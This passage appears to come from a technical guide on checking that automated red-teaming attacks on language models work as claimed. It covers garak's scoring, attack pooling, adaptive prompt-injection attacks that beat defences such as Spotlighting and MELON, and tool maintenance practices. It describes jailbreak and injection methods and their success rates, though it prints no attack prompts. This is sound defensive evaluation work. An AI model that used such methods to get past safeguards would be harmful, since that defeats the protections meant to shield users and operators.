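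ThreatenJSON, a probe about getting output in the JSON data format, fails that test badly. Its mean pass rate is 36.2% and its standard deviation is 47.1 points, which is possible only if most models pass almost every time or almost never. A target that fails every time, the worst possible result, gets a Z-score of −0.8, which isn't low enough to count as "much worse than average".

A very small standard deviation causes the opposite problem. On a probe called Tag, the panel averaged 99.8% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. A target that passed 97% of the time would score an alarming −3.2, despite being less than three points below the average. garak therefore never uses a standard deviation below a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 2 points, chosen here for illustration, the same target would score −1.4. The minimum accounts for the panel being an incomplete sample of all models, and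 it avoids dividing by zero when every panel model gets the same score.

### When a broken attack looks normal

That last case is the most dangerous for validation. Suppose a bug makes a probe send blank messages. Every panel model passes every time, so the mean is 100% and the standard deviation is zero, which garak replaces with its minimum. A new model also passes every time, so its score equals the mean and its Z-score is zero. The report then labels the model competitive, with no indication that the attack never took place.

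Partial faults can be just as hard to see. A fault that removes the same proportion of successes on every model shrinks the panel's average, its spread and the target's score by that proportion, so the Z-score doesn't change. The invented example below again uses a minimum standard deviation of 2 points.

| Successes lost to the fault | Panel's mean ASR | Standard deviation | Target's ASR | Z-score |
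|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20 points | 40% | +1.0 |
| 80% | 12% | 4 points | 8% | +1.0 |
| 95% | 3% | 1 point, raised to 2 | 2% | +0.5 |
| All | 0% | 0 points, raised to 2 | 0% | 0 |

In this example, an attack that has lost four fifths of its successes produces exactly the same Z-score as a sound one. Real faults are rarely so uniform, but a normal-looking Z-score is still no evidence that the port is correct. The mean success rate in the second column is a better check for faults, particularly if the original attack's results on similar models are available.

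Three entries in the May 2025 file show a mean pass rate of 100% and a standard deviation of zero. One of them is for stored prompts from the AutoDAN attack, paired with a detector designed for a different jailbreak, DAN. In the same file, the same prompts have a mean pass rate of 67.1% and a standard deviation of 28.8 points with a second detector, which looks for the absence of a refusal.

The prompts therefore did affect the models. The most likely explanation is that the first detector looks for signs of the DAN character, which AutoDAN's prompts don't ask the target to play. A target that never complied would score +1.1 with the second detector and 0 with the first. Because garak keeps the lower grade, a target with a perfect pass rate would get an average result, and nothing in that result would show that the detector was at fault.

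An entry like this can also be correct. Another of the three looks for toxic text, and ordinary models may never have produced any in response to it. The statistics are the same either way, so a tester needs a positive control to tell a broken probe from a harmless one. Until someone has run that control, the tool should report "no information" instead of a Z-score for any probe on which the whole panel agrees.

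### Renewing the panel

A panel needs replacing when it no longer separates models. Common signs are that new targets regularly do better than every model in it, or that attacks that once had middling scores have drifted towards 0% or 100%. A provider can also force a change by withdrawing a hosted model, since new attacks can't be scored against it.

Renewing the panel changes a target's relative scores even if the target stays the same. Suppose the target that passed the past-tense probe 60% of the time is compared with a newer panel, which averages 55% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Its Z-score falls from +1.4 to about +0.3. garak's developers intend this kind of change and expect overall scores to get worse from one version to the next. They advise comparing overall scores only between runs with the same version and configuration.

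Adding one model to the panel can noticeably change the mean pass rate. When the developers updated the May 2025 calibration, the mean pass rate for ThreatenJSON rose from 33.3% to 36.2%. Adding a model that passed every time to a panel of 22 would produce exactly this increase.

Grades based on only a few reference models are even more sensitive to changes in those models. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades a system's safety by comparing it with a composite of the two best open-weight models under 15 billion parameters. A system is "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as that reference, and "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 and up to 3 times as many. If the reference's rate of violating answers fell from 4% to 2%, an unchanged system at 5% would drop from Good to Fair.

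Testers can keep results comparable by running the old and new panels side by side once, and by keeping a few open-weight models from one panel to the next. Because these models don't change, a shift in the success rate on one of them that is larger than chance would explain must come from the attack, the judge or the settings. A developer who wants a private panel can build one with a tool described in garak's *analyze*, which calculates a calibration from saved reports. The reports must come from the same version of garak, so old models may need rerunning after an upgrade.

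Results can't be compared over time if the panel, requests, attacks and judges all change at once. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, the average gap between plain and attacked requests fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.6 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress in safety, because all four had changed between the versions.

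## Comparing the attack with the strongest attacks known

An attack that separates the models in a panel can still be much weaker than the attacks a capable person would use. Suppose a port succeeds on 30% of requests against a new target, and nobody can find a fault in its code. That figure measures the target well if the best attackers would reach 35%, but it badly understates the risk if they would reach 95%. To find out which, the tester has to run the port and stronger attacks on the same target. This comparison counts the natural weaknesses that other attacks find and the port misses, whereas the binarization test plants one weakness for an attack to find.

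### How AttackBench scores image attacks

Nobody knows the best possible attack on an image classifier, but a tester can approximate it by running many attacks and keeping the best result for each image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this with 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' creators.

1. Run an attack on every picture, allowing at most 2,000 passes through the classifier, and record the smallest distortion that fooled it.
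2. Repeat this for every attack. The smallest distortion that any attack found for each picture becomes the result of an imaginary best attack.
3. For each attack, plot the classifier's accuracy against the distortion limit, and measure the area under the curve. Stop at the limit where the best attack leaves no accuracy. A smaller area means a stronger attack.
4. Compare the attack's area with the best attack's area:

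optimality = (C − attack's area) / (C − best attack's area)

C is the area that would remain if every attack failed. An attack that always fails scores 0%, and one that matches the pool on every picture scores 100%. The final score is the average over several classifiers.

In this invented example, the classifier initially labels all three pictures correctly, and the numbers under each picture are the distortions each attack needs. The best attack needs a distortion of 6 for the hardest picture, so C is 6.

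| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Area | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 | 86% |
| Attack B | 5 | 3 | 10 | 4.7 | 57% |
| Best of the pool | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.7 | 100% |

With no distortion limit, both attacks have a success rate of 100%. The optimality score separates them because B usually needs more distortion.

The score depends on which attacks are in the pool. If they all miss the same weakness, an attack can score 100% and still be far from the best possible. A large and varied pool makes this less likely. Even the highest-scoring attacks in AttackBench fell slightly short of 100%, so other attacks in the pool must have done better in some cases.

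### One attack with scores of 90.9% and 26%

APGD, a widely used gradient attack, shows how much the implementation matters. In one set of tests on small images, the original code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, attributes the 90.9% to the version in another library, AdvLib, which did about as well as the original.

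These figures are optimality scores, not success rates. Without a distortion limit, ART's version still fooled the classifiers on 98.8% of pictures, so a tester who looked only at that figure would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Cinà and colleagues traced the low score to ART's default of starting the search from five random points, while the other two versions start from one. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack could look for smaller distortions. The gap might shrink if more passes were allowed.

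On larger images, the original code was weaker. AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% and 97% under two measures of distortion, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The two versions use different loss functions by default, so they optimise different quantities. A port that exactly matched the original would have passed a comparison with the reference implementation and still missed most of what APGD can do. Pooling can reveal this kind of fault because it doesn't use the original as the standard.

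### A score for text attacks

Text has no natural equivalent of distortion, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a disguise several paragraphs long can preserve it. A tester can instead count the calls each attack makes to the target. The pool's best result for a request is then the fewest calls any attack needed to succeed.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, collected the kind of data such a score needs. They ran 11 attacks on 200 requests with up to 100 target calls per request, and recorded how the success rate grew with each call. They measured the budget in target calls because every attack makes them and anyone can count them. Providers also restrict these calls through quotas, abuse detection and account suspensions.

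Let A(b) be the share of requests that an attack breaks within b calls, and P(b) the share that at least one attack in the pool breaks within b calls. With a maximum of B calls, a score like AttackBench's is

score = [A(1) + A(2) + … + A(B)] / [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(B)]

He and colleagues don't calculate this score, but their published figures nearly determine it. If c is the average number of calls an attack uses per request, the average of A(1) to A(B) is 1 − (c − A(B)) / B. One attack, ReNeLLM, broke nearly every request within a few calls, so the pool's curve must lie between ReNeLLM's curve and 100%, which limits the other attacks' scores to a narrow range.

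| Attack | ASR on Llama 3.1 8B | Score | ASR on GPT-OSS-120B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99% | 98–100% | 97% | 94–100% |
| Best-of-N | 96% | 74–75% | 71% | 40–42% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85–86% | 22.5% | about 15% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 72–73% | 30.5% | 22–23% |

On Llama, TAP scores higher than Best-of-N because it succeeds sooner, although it succeeds on fewer requests overall. After five calls, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, the rates were 91.5% for TAP and 96% for Best-of-N. With 200 requests, chance could explain the gap after 100 calls but not the gap after five.

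On GPT-OSS-120B, TAP's score drops to about 15%. TAP, PAIR and ReNeLLM all used a small helper model with 7 billion parameters, so a better helper might raise TAP's score considerably. The score also excludes the helper's compute. ReNeLLM makes few calls to the target partly because it may rewrite a request many times before sending it.

Judging whether an attack succeeded takes more care with language models than with image classifiers. A program can check whether an image classifier's label has changed, but He and colleagues relied on Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, to recognise harmful answers. If it wrongly accepted some of ReNeLLM's answers, the pool looks too strong and every other attack's score is too low. There is some reason to suspect this, because when Fang and colleagues ran their 30 ports, including ReNeLLM, on GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-4o as the judge, the average success rate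 was 9.1%. A person should therefore read the response that sets the best result for each request.

Luck also makes the pool look stronger than it is. An attack may succeed on its first call by chance and never do so again, and a large pool has many chances to produce such a result. To correct for this, evaluators can run every attack several times and compare average success rates at each budget.

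The pool should include simple attacks, such as fixed templates and plain repeated requests. A fixed template from CodeAttack succeeded on 62% of the requests on Llama with one call, while PAIR and Best-of-N needed more than ten calls to do as well.

### Reading the curve

If an attack's success rate is still rising when it runs out of target calls, the call budget is probably too small. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a new rewriting attack succeeded on 14% of requests against Claude Haiku 5.5 with five target calls and on 31% with 40. TAP succeeded on 25% with 40 calls.

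A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the limit may be the kind of variation the attack tries rather than the number of attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares two ways of using 100 queries on the same defended Llama model. Varying a code-based version of the request raised the success rate from 4.7% to 67%, while varying the characters of the request raised it by 3 percentage points. Anyone who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that further attempts are useless against this target.

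### Attacks adapted to a defence

Even a large pool of published attacks lacks the attack that someone would write after studying the target. Such an attack is called adaptive, whereas a static attack uses inputs fixed in advance. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a competition with over 500 human participants. They chose the methods they expected to work best against each defence.

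Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks while reading material that may contain an injection. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

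That contrast combines the most striking results. The full figures, some of which are in the table, vary with the underlying model. PIGuard is a filter that looks for injections, and MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist them.

| Model | Added defence | Static attack | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
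| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | none | 5% | 96% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |

The 1% comes from using Spotlighting on a model that already had special training against injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely affected even the static attack.

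The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, so it couldn't show whether a defence made any difference. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With about 80 scenarios, that drop is too large to be due to chance. An adaptive attack can therefore show that a defence partly works, not only that it fails.

Static attacks can also exaggerate the difference between two models. MetaSecAlign appeared seven times as resistant as the Llama model it came from under static attacks, but the search broke both models almost every time.

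An adaptive attack gets its strength both from seeing how the target responds and from knowing how the defence works. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a different user request and treats any repeated action as a sign of injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

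Sometimes a small change to an existing attack is enough to defeat a defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work by Schwinn and Geisler on Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes a model's internal representations. They made three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation and reached 100% success on both released models. This attack manipulates the numbers that represent the input inside the model, so an ordinary user couldn't send it as text.

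### Where adaptive attacks fall short

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because injections cannot succeed against them in most of the scenarios the study used. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), developers still mostly use static attacks to test defences built around a model, and the field has no standard independent test that uses adaptive attacks.

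One defence of this kind did well in a long adaptive test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its injections over hundreds of rounds against nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Filters like this suit secrets that a program can recognise, but may not help when the harmful output has no fixed form.

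An attack described as adaptive isn't necessarily strong. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static and the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. The average success rate was higher with the adaptive attacks, rising from 21.7% to 41.8% on a small Qwen model and by 11.5 points on a small Llama model. These gains are far smaller than most of those in the table above. The defences, models and attackers all differ from those in the table, and an outsider can't tell from the success rates which difference matters most.

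An adaptive attack needs the same checks as any other attack generator. In *MetaPI* (2026), a GPT model used as the helper achieved a success rate of only 29%, because its safety training made it refuse to write injections. The judge also needs checking. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which earned a high score without proving anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

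### A government test on held-out tasks

An adapted attack might succeed only because its author tuned it to the test cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) guarded against this in a test it published in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this test, in which CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than the previous version.

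The team developed new attacks on a random sample of tasks from AgentDojo's office environment, then tested them on tasks it had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. Picking the best of several new attacks may have raised the 81% slightly, but it can't explain the 70-point gap. The results suggest that the team found a general weakness in the model.

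CAISI also repeated attacks for five malicious tasks, such as sending phishing emails or running a harmful program. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI suggests looking at each task separately, because the tasks differ in success rate and severity. A tool that reported only the average would not show how severe the attacks it missed were.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

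Competitions produce a wider range of attacks than a small team can. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyse one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack usually had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Participants found 8,648 successful attacks, including some against every model.

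The success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of all attempts, including people's first experiments, so they cannot be compared with an automated attack's success rate on a set of requests. Participants broke the models in a much larger share of scenarios, 13 of 37 (35%) for Opus and all 37 for Gemini.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same one-way pattern. The pattern may be somewhat exaggerated, because participants could take an attack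 that worked on one model and adapt it to another.

Someone who builds a static suite should therefore collect attacks that broke strong models, because attacks that broke only weak models can make a strong target look almost invulnerable. For example, the competition's organisers wanted to avoid helping attackers, so they publicly released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. A tester who used only those attacks on the same closed models would measure a success rate close to zero, even if the models had other weaknesses. The organisers will test a model on the full set on request.

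A single replay of a stored attack can also fail when the model has not changed and the weakness is still there. Many of the 2,679 successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, the repeat succeeded at least half the time.

### People compared with automated attackers

Human attackers have long been the benchmark for automated ones. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) compared experienced red teamers with six automated attacks. It also pooled the automated attacks, counting a request as a success if any of the six succeeded.

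| Defence | Best single automated attack | Pool of six | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

On DERTA, the pooled automated attacks succeeded almost twice as often as the best single attack, so a tester using only that attack would have missed almost half of the weaknesses the pool found. On LAT, the pool's success rate was nearly useless as an estimate of how often human attackers could succeed. However, this comparison favours people, because they could use several turns of conversation while the automated attacks sent a single message.

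Nasr and colleagues compared people with their evolutionary search on 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one of the hundreds of participants succeeded, while a single run of the search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69% of them. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

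By July 2026, an automated attacker had outperformed human attacks on one set of scenarios. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, against GPT-5.1 on the scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human red teamers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-Red wrote new attacks and could try them on the target first, while the human attacks came from the competition's existing data. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

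A strong automated attacker is now a sensible benchmark for a port when the goals and setting are fixed. People are still valuable for deciding what to attack.

The same research shows how replayed attacks become outdated. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the competition's human attacks on GPT-5.6, none of them really succeeded, but GPT-Red still succeeded just under 4% of the time by writing new attacks for the same kind of scenario. Other attackers might succeed more often, because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues kept these scenarios out of the training, but the model still had plenty of practice against GPT-Red, so an independent attacker would provide a better test.

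### The case for static suites

Static suites are useful because they take few resources to run and let a developer test every version of a system on exactly the same inputs. If a new version fails far more often than the old one, the system has probably become weaker. An adaptive search is worse at detecting this because it takes a different path each time. Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs of their search, so a change of several points could come from the attack alone.

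A static attack that succeeds is good evidence of a weakness, however old the attack is. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an adaptive attack that had some success against most defences that had stopped the static one. But it sometimes did worse than the static attack, particularly against weak defences, because its rules required every injection to differ from the known ones. Running both kinds of attack and counting a success by either avoids this problem.

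A more serious objection is that an attacker with unlimited resources isn't a realistic threat. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. Real attackers may lose their accounts after a few dozen suspicious requests. Participants in the competition could also see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. A defence that fails under such conditions may still stop most attacks in practice, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

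Still, attackers needed far less than unlimited resources to break many of the defences. When the evolutionary search succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. An attacker can also develop an attack on one model, where failures matter little, and then use it on another. The attacks that broke Opus would have been well suited to this.

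Plotting the attack's success rate against its budget helps readers who disagree about how large a budget is realistic, provided the report also states what the attacker knew. A reader who expects a provider to block an account after 20 attempts can check the rate at 20, and one worried about a well-funded attacker can check the rate at larger budgets.

### Which claims need an adaptive attack

Whether a tester needs an adaptive attack depends on what the report is going to claim.

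| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The target has a particular weakness | One success that a person has checked, from any attack |
| A new version is no worse against known attacks | The same static suite on both versions, with enough repetitions |
| A port reproduces a published technique | A comparison with the original attack, without adapting either |
| The target resists the attacks in a suite | Results from attacks that have passed the earlier checks |
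| A defence works against attackers who know about it | An adaptive attack on the whole defended system, with a stated budget |
| One target is more robust than another | Adaptive attacks on both, with equal budgets and effort |
| An attack generator is close to the strongest available | A comparison with a pool that includes adaptive attacks and, where possible, people |

Most automated red-teaming reports show only that the target resisted the attacks in a suite, but readers easily take this to mean that the target is robust. AgentDojo's static attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 0% of scenarios, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of them. A report based on the static attack alone could accurately have given the 0% figure, but it would have been wrong to claim that the model resists prompt injection.

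## Accepting an attack into a tool and keeping it valid

Most people who run a red-teaming tool never test its attacks. They rely on the maintainers to check each attack before adding it, and on someone to repeat those checks when the code or the models change. The written rules for contributors to garak, PyRIT and Inspect Evals deal mainly with code quality, and none of the three projects sets a minimum success rate for a new attack.

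### What the projects require

Garak's *Writing a Probe* asks for probes that are novel, demonstrated and substantial. A probe counts as demonstrated if a research article or an experiment shows that it works and gets something from the model that was unavailable without it. This is close to the rule that an attack has to beat repeated plain requests. But the article will normally describe the original code, so a contributor could meet the requirement even if their port stops after one attempt.

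A substantial probe has at least about 30 prompts. If all 30 fail, the attack's true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

Garak's maintainers suggest trying a new probe on Llama 2 7B Chat, which they call "notoriously tricky" to get to behave badly. An easier model would be better for telling a broken probe from a sound one. The guide to extending garak also suggests a dry run with a blank target and a detector that passes every answer, which shows only that the code runs. Contributors must write tests for their code and pass the whole existing test suite. The maintainers review almost every contribution, according to garak's rules.

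PyRIT's rules are similar. According to Microsoft's *Contributing*, only a member of the company's AI red team can merge a change, after checking that it comes with tests and updated documentation. Microsoft expects unit tests for all new functionality and recommends replacing calls to models with prepared answers, like those of the scripted targets described earlier. Such tests can catch a loop that ends early if the contributor thinks to test for that. The rules include nothing about comparing a port with its paper.

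Microsoft wants attacks in PyRIT to be generic, so ports can depart from the original paper. Even if a paper prescribes a specific path, the PyRIT version should work with the toolkit's general converters and judges. This makes attacks easier to combine, which helps people looking for weaknesses, but PyRIT's success rate for a named technique may come from a different judge than the paper's.

Microsoft publishes more evidence about PyRIT's judges. The company's red team and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred pairs of prompts and responses (Song, 2026, *Scoring Scorers*). PyRIT compares its judges' scores with these human grades. When a scan uses a judge that the team has already evaluated, the tool prints the judge's measured accuracy beside the attack results. Tools could also print how often each attack succeeded on its positive controls, so that readers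 would know whether a 0% result was meaningful.

Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 120 evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, used to have the strictest rules of the three. Its *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* told contributors to choose a benchmark with published results, compare their own results with those, and explain any discrepancy in writing. Its *Evaluation Checklist* also required a report on whether the evaluation measures what its name claims. For each model tested, contributors had to analyse all the transcripts, or a random 100 if there were more. A human maintainer then reviewed the code.

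The project could not keep this up as it grew. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that the project has accepted no new evaluation code since 8 May 2026. Authors keep their code in their own repositories, and the project lists it in a register with a link to one exact version. The project automatically checks that the link works. Claude, an AI reviewer, then checks that the code looks runnable, matches its description and contains nothing malicious. Authors can now choose whether to add a comparison with published results to their listing, but a change to those results alone doesn't trigger the AI review.

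| Project | Code review | Tests of new code | Comparison with published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Nearly always | Required | Not required, but needs evidence that the technique works |
| PyRIT | Always | Required | Not mentioned |
| Inspect Evals before May 2026 | Always | Required | Required |
| Inspect Evals register | By an AI and a human reviewer | Not required | Optional |

Some of the difficulty comes from outside the tool projects. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), by the maintainers of Inspect Evals, lists poorly documented reference implementations among the main obstacles to reproducing results.

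Newer tools have looser rules. AVISE's *Contributing a Security Evaluation Test* requires every existing test to pass but only suggests that contributors write new ones. The security company SpecterOps released Jailbreaker in June 2026, with versions of PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and other attacks. In *Jailbreaker*, Gupta (2026) says the tool runs plain requests for comparison and keeps a full record of each run, but gives no rule for deciding whether a ported attack is good enough to include.

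A careful reviewer may well compare a ported attack with its paper even when the project's rules don't require it. But users can't know which attacks were checked this way unless the project publishes the results.

### What a probe's name leaves out

garak's versions of TAP and PAIR show why users need more than the name of an attack. garak has a probe called TAP that runs the real search, with one helper model to write attacks and another to rank them. It is off by default. A default scan instead uses TAPCached, which sends stored prompts from an earlier TAP search. Anyone who reads "TAP" in the results of a default scan is looking at a static attack.

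The PAIR probe in garak reuses the TAP code with what the documentation calls PAIR settings. The paper that introduced TAP describes PAIR as the special case with one branch at each step and no pruning of weak candidates. But garak's documentation lists four branches and pruning as the defaults for both probes. Unless other code overrides these values, a user who runs PAIR gets TAP with two parallel searches. Both probes also default to a single base request, which is too few to estimate a success rate.

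garak's developers don't present their scores as measurements. In the FAQ, they answer the question of whether the results have scientific validity with a plain "No", and garak still had that answer in November 2026. The reason they give is the lack of a common scale. The rules for contributors add that the project is for "discovery rather than benchmarking" and is comfortable with moving targets. A confirmed success found with garak is still good evidence of a weakness, but a low success rate needs the other checks.

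### Three public defects

In one public case, a study of jailbreaks found that GCG's optimised suffixes succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna-13B, and a reader pointed out that the original GCG paper reported over 95%. The gap arose because the researchers had reused existing suffixes instead of running GCG's search for their own model and requests, not because they had used a stricter judge, as the reader suspected. The code had no bug for a review to find. Once the researchers ran the search, GCG did about as well as other effective jailbreaks, and they corrected their paper.

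In the issue list for GCG's original code, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, a user called leileqiTHU reported a problem with the "input slice" for Llama 2 7B Chat and submitted a fix. GCG uses slices, which are ranges of token positions, to track where the request, the suffix and the desired reply begin and end. An error of one position can make the search optimise for the wrong token. The report and the fix were both still open when Ecosyste.ms recorded them, as was another user's complaint that they could not reproduce the paper's output.

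The titles don't include the effect on success rates, but other token corrections have raised GCG's success rate considerably on the same model. If a port copies a fault in the reference implementation, the two will still agree, so comparing them won't reveal the fault.

The third set of defects affected several tools. Besides the template and filter faults described earlier, *AdversariaLLM* corrected wrong end-of-turn tokens and wrong input-length limits that had caused software to truncate long prompts inconsistently. Inconsistent truncation is most likely to affect attacks with long conversations, because the tool may remove early turns that later ones depend on.

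In all three cases, as with DeepSec, someone who had neither written nor run the attack reported the fault. A project therefore benefits from making faults easy to report. According to *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), Inspect Evals now accepts code changes only from approved contributors, but anyone can report a fault and upload the logs that demonstrate it.

### Version numbers for attacks

Repairing an attack makes its old results hard to compare with new ones. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* therefore gives every task a version number and letter, such as 3-A. Maintainers raise the number after any change that could affect results, including a bug fix, a new prompt or a different scoring rule. They change the letter when users have to call the task differently.

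Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* works through an example with MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. Version 4 increased the time limit for each sample. In the guide's illustrative figures, GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4, a gap of 4.6 points. Rerunning GPT-4o on version 4 reduces the gap to 3.5 points, and running GPT-5 on version 3 reduces it to 3.1. All three gaps are within sampling error, so this evidence doesn't justify crediting GPT-5 with an improvement.

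Both remedies are harder to use with attacks because the old target or the original helper model may no longer be available. If only the judge has changed, the tester can rescore saved answers instead.

### Helper models and judges that change

A version number for the code isn't enough if the attack depends on models that can change separately. By default, garak's TAP probe uses Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410, a downloadable model with a date in its name, as its helper model, and gpt-5-nano, a hosted model that the probe names without a date, as its ranking model. The provider could replace the version behind the gpt-5-nano name, and the search would then rank its candidates differently even though garak's code hadn't changed.

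PyRIT partly solves this problem for judges. According to Song, it calculates a hash, a short identifying code, from the settings that could affect a judge's verdicts, such as its model, instructions, scoring scale and temperature. If a user changes one of these settings, the hash changes, and PyRIT won't show the old judge's accuracy for the new one. When someone requests an evaluation, PyRIT also ignores the stored figures if the human-labelled data or the definition of a harm has changed.

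A developer could hash an attack's prompts, defaults, helper model and stopping rule in the same way. But the hash would stay the same if a provider changed a hosted model without renaming it. Microsoft reruns the example code in PyRIT's documentation partly to notice such changes. A positive control would be more sensitive, since example code may still run without errors after a helper model starts refusing.

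JudgeZoo, a package released with AdversariaLLM, contains 13 judges from earlier work. It warns users when their setup differs from the published one, such as when they choose another underlying model. Similar warnings would also be good for attacks, since many users have legitimate reasons to change a default and only need to know that their results are no longer comparable.

### Stored traces and repeated controls

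When a success rate changes unexpectedly, a stored trace is often the only way to find out why. garak saves the model settings, every prompt and response, and the scores. AdversariaLLM also stores token IDs, and it records the effort spent finding a prompt separately from the effort spent sampling answers. If an attack uses a helper model, the trace should also include the helper's instructions and answers. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether the helper or the target refused.

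The checks to repeat depend on what has changed.

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Code only, with no intended effect | Replay saved answers and confirm that every prompt is identical |
| A prompt, default or stopping rule | Scripted targets, positive controls and the comparison with the original |
| The helper model | Refusal and drift tests, positive controls and part of the panel |
| The judge | Rescore saved answers and label a new sample by hand |
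| A software library | Token IDs for the harmless test conversation |
| Nothing for several months | One positive control and one open-weight panel model |

The last row covers hosted helpers and judges that may have changed without notice. A control with a harmless codeword takes few requests, so a project can schedule it automatically. The full comparison with the original may take hundreds, and most projects will save it for changes that could affect the attack's behaviour.

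### Retiring old attacks

Attacks also lose value as targets improve. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, was released in February 2024 with 18 attack methods, and its news list has no entries after that month. Attacks from that time can still work on some models, but others, such as TAP, failed completely on GPT-5.1.

Keeping outdated attacks in a default scan costs money and can distort the results. Suppose a tool averages the success rates of ten attacks, of which two succeed on 60% of requests and eight no longer work on any recent model. The average is 12%, and every attack that goes out of date lowers it further without any target becoming safer.

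An attack that passes its positive controls but fails on every recent panel model is still sound code. A project can remove it from the default scan but keep it available for testing older targets, or for checking that a new version of a system hasn't brought back an old weakness. garak already has a setting for whether each probe runs in default scans. If an attack fails its controls, the project should withdraw it until someone has repaired it.

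### Official requirements on test strength

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do. They also commit to matching the abilities of realistic attackers and to testing safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The code is voluntary, and it specifies no budget, success rate or positive control. A developer with a badly ported new attack might believe in good faith that the test was strong enough, although one who relied only on old static attacks would struggle to call them state of the art.

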